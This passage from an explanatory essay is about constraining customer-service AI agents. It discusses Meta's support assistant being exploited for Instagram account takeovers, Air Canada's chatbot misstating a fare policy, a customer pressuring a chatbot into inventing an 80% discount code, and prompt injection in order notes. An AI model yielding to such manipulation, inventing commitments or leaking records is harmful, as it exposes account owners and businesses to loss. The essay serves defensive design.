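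Reports also differ on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a texted code, protected users. Meta says attackers could log in after a reset only if the owner hadn't turned it on. The hackers who released the video said the same, and Engadget corrected its story on 10 June to say that protected accounts had received resets but stayed secure. But Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that attackers could complete the second check by changing the email address. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that Jane Manchun Wong, a well-known app researcher, lost an account that had two-factor authentication turned on.

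Meta's version is more likely, because the hackers had reason to boast that their method worked on any account. But Meta's count by definition excludes accounts with two-factor authentication, so if attackers did take Wong's account this way, it isn't among the 20,225.

It is also unclear how quickly Meta fixed the vulnerability. Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the outstanding reset links. But The Next Web reports that more users lost their accounts the day after Meta declared the problem fixed. Members of one Telegram channel claimed that Meta had only removed a button from the app and left the service behind it running, according to Android Authority. That claim is unconfirmed and contradicts Meta's letter, but any company could make the mistake of hiding a button while its server still accepts the request, which doesn't limit what an attacker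 can do.

### Proof of ownership

A company can't sensibly set a monetary limit on account takeovers, because the loss falls mostly on the account's owner and the company can't know how much a username or a private message is worth to them.

Limiting the number of changes isn't enough either. From 17 April to 31 May, attackers took over at most about 460 accounts a day on average. A daily cap on resets might have slowed them, but they would still have taken over accounts each day until they reached the cap.

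What fits is a yes-or-no rule: nobody can change an account's login details without proving control of something already on the account. At the invented shop, the process could work like this:

1. The agent asks the gate to start a change of email address. It can't choose the account, because the gate takes that from the login.
2. The gate sends a one-time code to the email address or phone number already on the account.
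3. The customer types the code into a form that goes directly to the gate. The model never receives it and has no way to vouch for it.
4. If the code is right, the gate makes the change and notifies the old address.

A locked-out customer can't log in, so they have to name the account, but the code still goes only to the contact details on file. A name, postcode or location doesn't prove that someone owns the account. Meta's assistant apparently relied on location, according to Engadget, and the attackers faked it.

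The hard case is a customer who has lost access to both their email and their phone. Account recovery exists largely for such people, and Meta told Isaac and Tan that its support agents had increased the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year. Refusing all of them would be safe but cruel. The shop could have staff decide these cases, then send warnings to the old email address and phone and wait a few days before making the change. Staff can be deceived too, but the delay gives the real owner a chance to object. Some of the Instagram victims had no such chance and told 404 Media that they couldn't reach a human.

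The agent should also have no tool that turns off two-factor authentication. If Meta's explanation is right, two-factor authentication protected thousands of people because changing the password didn't turn it off.

An impostor who takes over an account can also cause financial losses without going through the refund gate, by spending the owner's store credit or having a $2,000 parcel sent to a different address. The shop could freeze store credit and delivery address changes for a few days after any change of login details, and require a one-time code before redirecting an order.

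### Promises without a tool call

An agent can commit the company to something just by saying it. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused to pay.

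*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Tribunal member Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

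Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. A customer making that claim has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly told them something inaccurate or misleading, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract.

A false promise may cost the shop more if the customer acts on it. Suppose the invented shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that a $200 final-sale lamp is refundable. If the customer already owns the lamp and does nothing differently, they may have lost nothing by believing the agent. If they buy the lamp because of the agent's promise, their claim looks much like Moffatt's. The gate would refuse the refund in both cases, but in the second the shop might have to pay anyway.

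Companies shouldn't read too much into one small-claims ruling. In a post to other academics, the law professor Steve Hedley called it a "low-level decision" with superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the ruling doesn't deal with the particular ways language models go wrong. It also leaves open whether the company that built a faulty AI system owes anything to the customer, a question the litigator Meghan Bridges raises in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*.

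*Moffatt* is the only chatbot ruling that *The Bot Gave Away the Store* cites in arguing for a broader rule. The essay would apply apparent authority, which binds a business to what it led a reasonable customer to believe its agent could do. The customer could then hold the business to the promise itself.

Both approaches protect customers only if it was reasonable for them to believe the agent. Presumably, that would be hard to show for someone who had spent an hour pressuring the agent, and much easier for an honest customer who asked one question and got a wrong answer.

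### The 80% discount

The best-known story of a customer who wore an agent down is unconfirmed. It comes from a 6 February 2026 post by the user PerfectHumor216 on Reddit's UK legal-advice forum. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* retells it without citing another source or naming the business.

In that account, a customer of a small UK company spent an hour persuading its chatbot to invent a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code wasn't valid. If £8,000 was the full price, the discount would have cost the business about £6,400.

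Whether or not it happened, the story illustrates what a gate can and can't do. The checkout accepted only codes that the company had issued, so the invented one didn't work there. A shop that counts discounts toward its session ceiling gets the same protection. But neither measure stops the agent from offering a discount that exists only in the chat, which is how the owner ended up in an argument about whether to honour one.

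### Limiting what an agent can promise

A company can have its own software, instead of the model, show customers the most important statements. When the gate approves a $90 refund, the software can display a confirmation with the amount and a reference number. When a customer asks about the returns policy, it can show the approved text instead of the model's paraphrase. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct page, but that didn't help the airline because the reply itself was wrong.

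Code can also check the agent's replies before the customer gets them. If the gate has blocked a $200 refund on order B and the agent drafts a reply promising $200, the software can hold the message because no approved refund matches that amount. But this check would miss "you'll get all your money back", which makes the same promise without a number. A second model would catch more of these promises but would also make mistakes. The company can't limit promises as firmly as it limits payments unless it replaces free conversation about refunds with fixed text.

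A disclaimer is a poor substitute. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that boilerplate warnings shouldn't let a business escape its chatbot's promises. Courts may not go that far, but a shop would be unwise to rely on that.

### Other customers' records

Reading a record doesn't count toward the refund ceiling. If the agent's order tool accepts any order number and its login gives access to the whole database, a customer can ask about other people's orders. The agent might then reveal what those people bought and where they live.

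The limit that fits is to restrict each session to its own customer's data. As with refunds, the customer's identity comes from the login:

```
look_up_order(order_id):              # the model supplies only this
    customer = from the login         # never from the model

    find the order with this number that belongs to customer
    if there is none: answer "no such order"

    return items, dates, delivery status,
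           last four digits of the card
```

The answer is the same whether the order doesn't exist or belongs to someone else. Otherwise, an attacker could find out which order numbers are real by trying them one at a time.

Enforcing the ownership check in the database as well is safer. Many databases can restrict a connection to one customer's rows. If a developer later adds a search tool and forgets the check, the database still returns nothing about anyone else.

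The tool should also return only what the conversation needs, because an attacker can't get the model to reveal data it never received. The agent needs only the last four digits of a card to tell a customer where a refund will go, so the full number never has to enter the model's input. Staff notes about suspected fraud should stay out too.

Restricting the session to one customer doesn't help if an impostor is logged in as that customer. The shop could ask for a one-time code before showing a full address or an old invoice, though this would cause honest customers some annoyance. It might require a code every time for records of sensitive purchases, such as the pharmacy records that some of TACT-Bench's simulated customers wanted.

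Indirect injection is a different problem because the session and the data belong to the same honest customer. Text planted in an order note might get the agent to send that customer's details to the attacker, so the shop has to limit where information can go as well as what the agent can read. The gate could allow only chat replies and messages to the contact details on file, and remove outside links and images from the agent's messages. FORGE's rule against emailing secrets to outsiders is one such limit.

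If an agent remembers earlier conversations, the ownership check on orders should also cover what it remembers from each customer. If all sessions share one memory, a customer may be able to extract what the agent learned from another, even when the order tool works correctly.

Leaks are also harder to measure than refunds. Attackers inside the Instagram accounts could have read private messages, dates of birth and contact details, but Meta says it doesn't know what information they accessed, if any. A shop can't set a sensible ceiling on a loss it may never be able to measure, but it can log every record the agent opens so that it knows whom to warn.

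### Small refunds that nobody is owed

A refund can pass every check on the amount and still break the returns policy. Under a $150 ceiling, a hijacked agent can refund $140 for a jacket that the customer kept past the return deadline. Agents can make such mistakes in ordinary sessions too, as in the Skilder tests.

Code can prevent part of this by checking whether a refund is eligible. A gate that compares two dates could have settled TACT-Bench's late returns, which three of the models usually got wrong. A gate can also look up whether the item was a final sale, whether the shop has already refunded it and whether the warehouse has received it.

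Other facts aren't in any record. If a customer reports that a vase arrived cracked, the shop knows only that it delivered a vase. The gate can allow less money for such claims than for ones it can verify:

| What the shop's records show | Most the agent may refund |
|---|---|
| The warehouse has opened and accepted the return | $150 |
| The parcel is overdue, and the delivery company has no record of delivering it | $150 |
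| The parcel arrived, and only the customer's word supports the claim | $30 |
| The item was a final sale, or the deadline has passed | $0, and staff decide any exception |

The gate assumes by default that the customer's word is the only evidence, and allows a larger refund only when a record supports the claim. If an attacker gets the agent to report a parcel missing when the delivery company has marked it as delivered, the attacker can get at most $30.

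The lower limit can make the attack unprofitable. Suppose each try costs $3 and succeeds 6% of the time, the rate at which Opus 4.8 took unauthorized actions in TACT-Bench. With a $150 limit, the attacker earns an average of $9 per try, for a profit of $6. With a $30 limit, the attacker earns $1.80 and loses money. At the six models' average rate of 17.3%, the attacker still makes a profit of about $2.19 per try with a $30 limit, so a shop with a weaker agent would need a lower limit or would have to allow each customer only one such refund every few months. These rates cover every kind of forbidden action, so they are only a rough guide to refunds.

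The $30 limit also delays refunds for honest customers. Someone whose parcel was stolen from the doorstep has to wait for staff to decide on any refund above that amount, because the delivery record counts against their claim.

Reviewing refunds afterwards catches some of the bad ones that the gate can't, because the shop often learns more once it has paid. Records may later show that a parcel the customer reported missing was delivered, or that a promised return never arrived. Software can compare each week's refunds with these later records and pass the conflicts to staff. The shop probably won't get the money back, but it may find that most of the bad refunds share a reason and that one more rule in the gate would have stopped them.

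The same kind of review should cover changes that involve no money. According to the dates in Maine's listing, the Instagram takeovers went on for 44 days before Meta discovered them. Meta then used its own records to work out which accounts had probably been affected. If those records also include the address each reset link was sent to, Meta could probably have found the problem in April by counting, each day, the links sent to addresses that weren't on the account.
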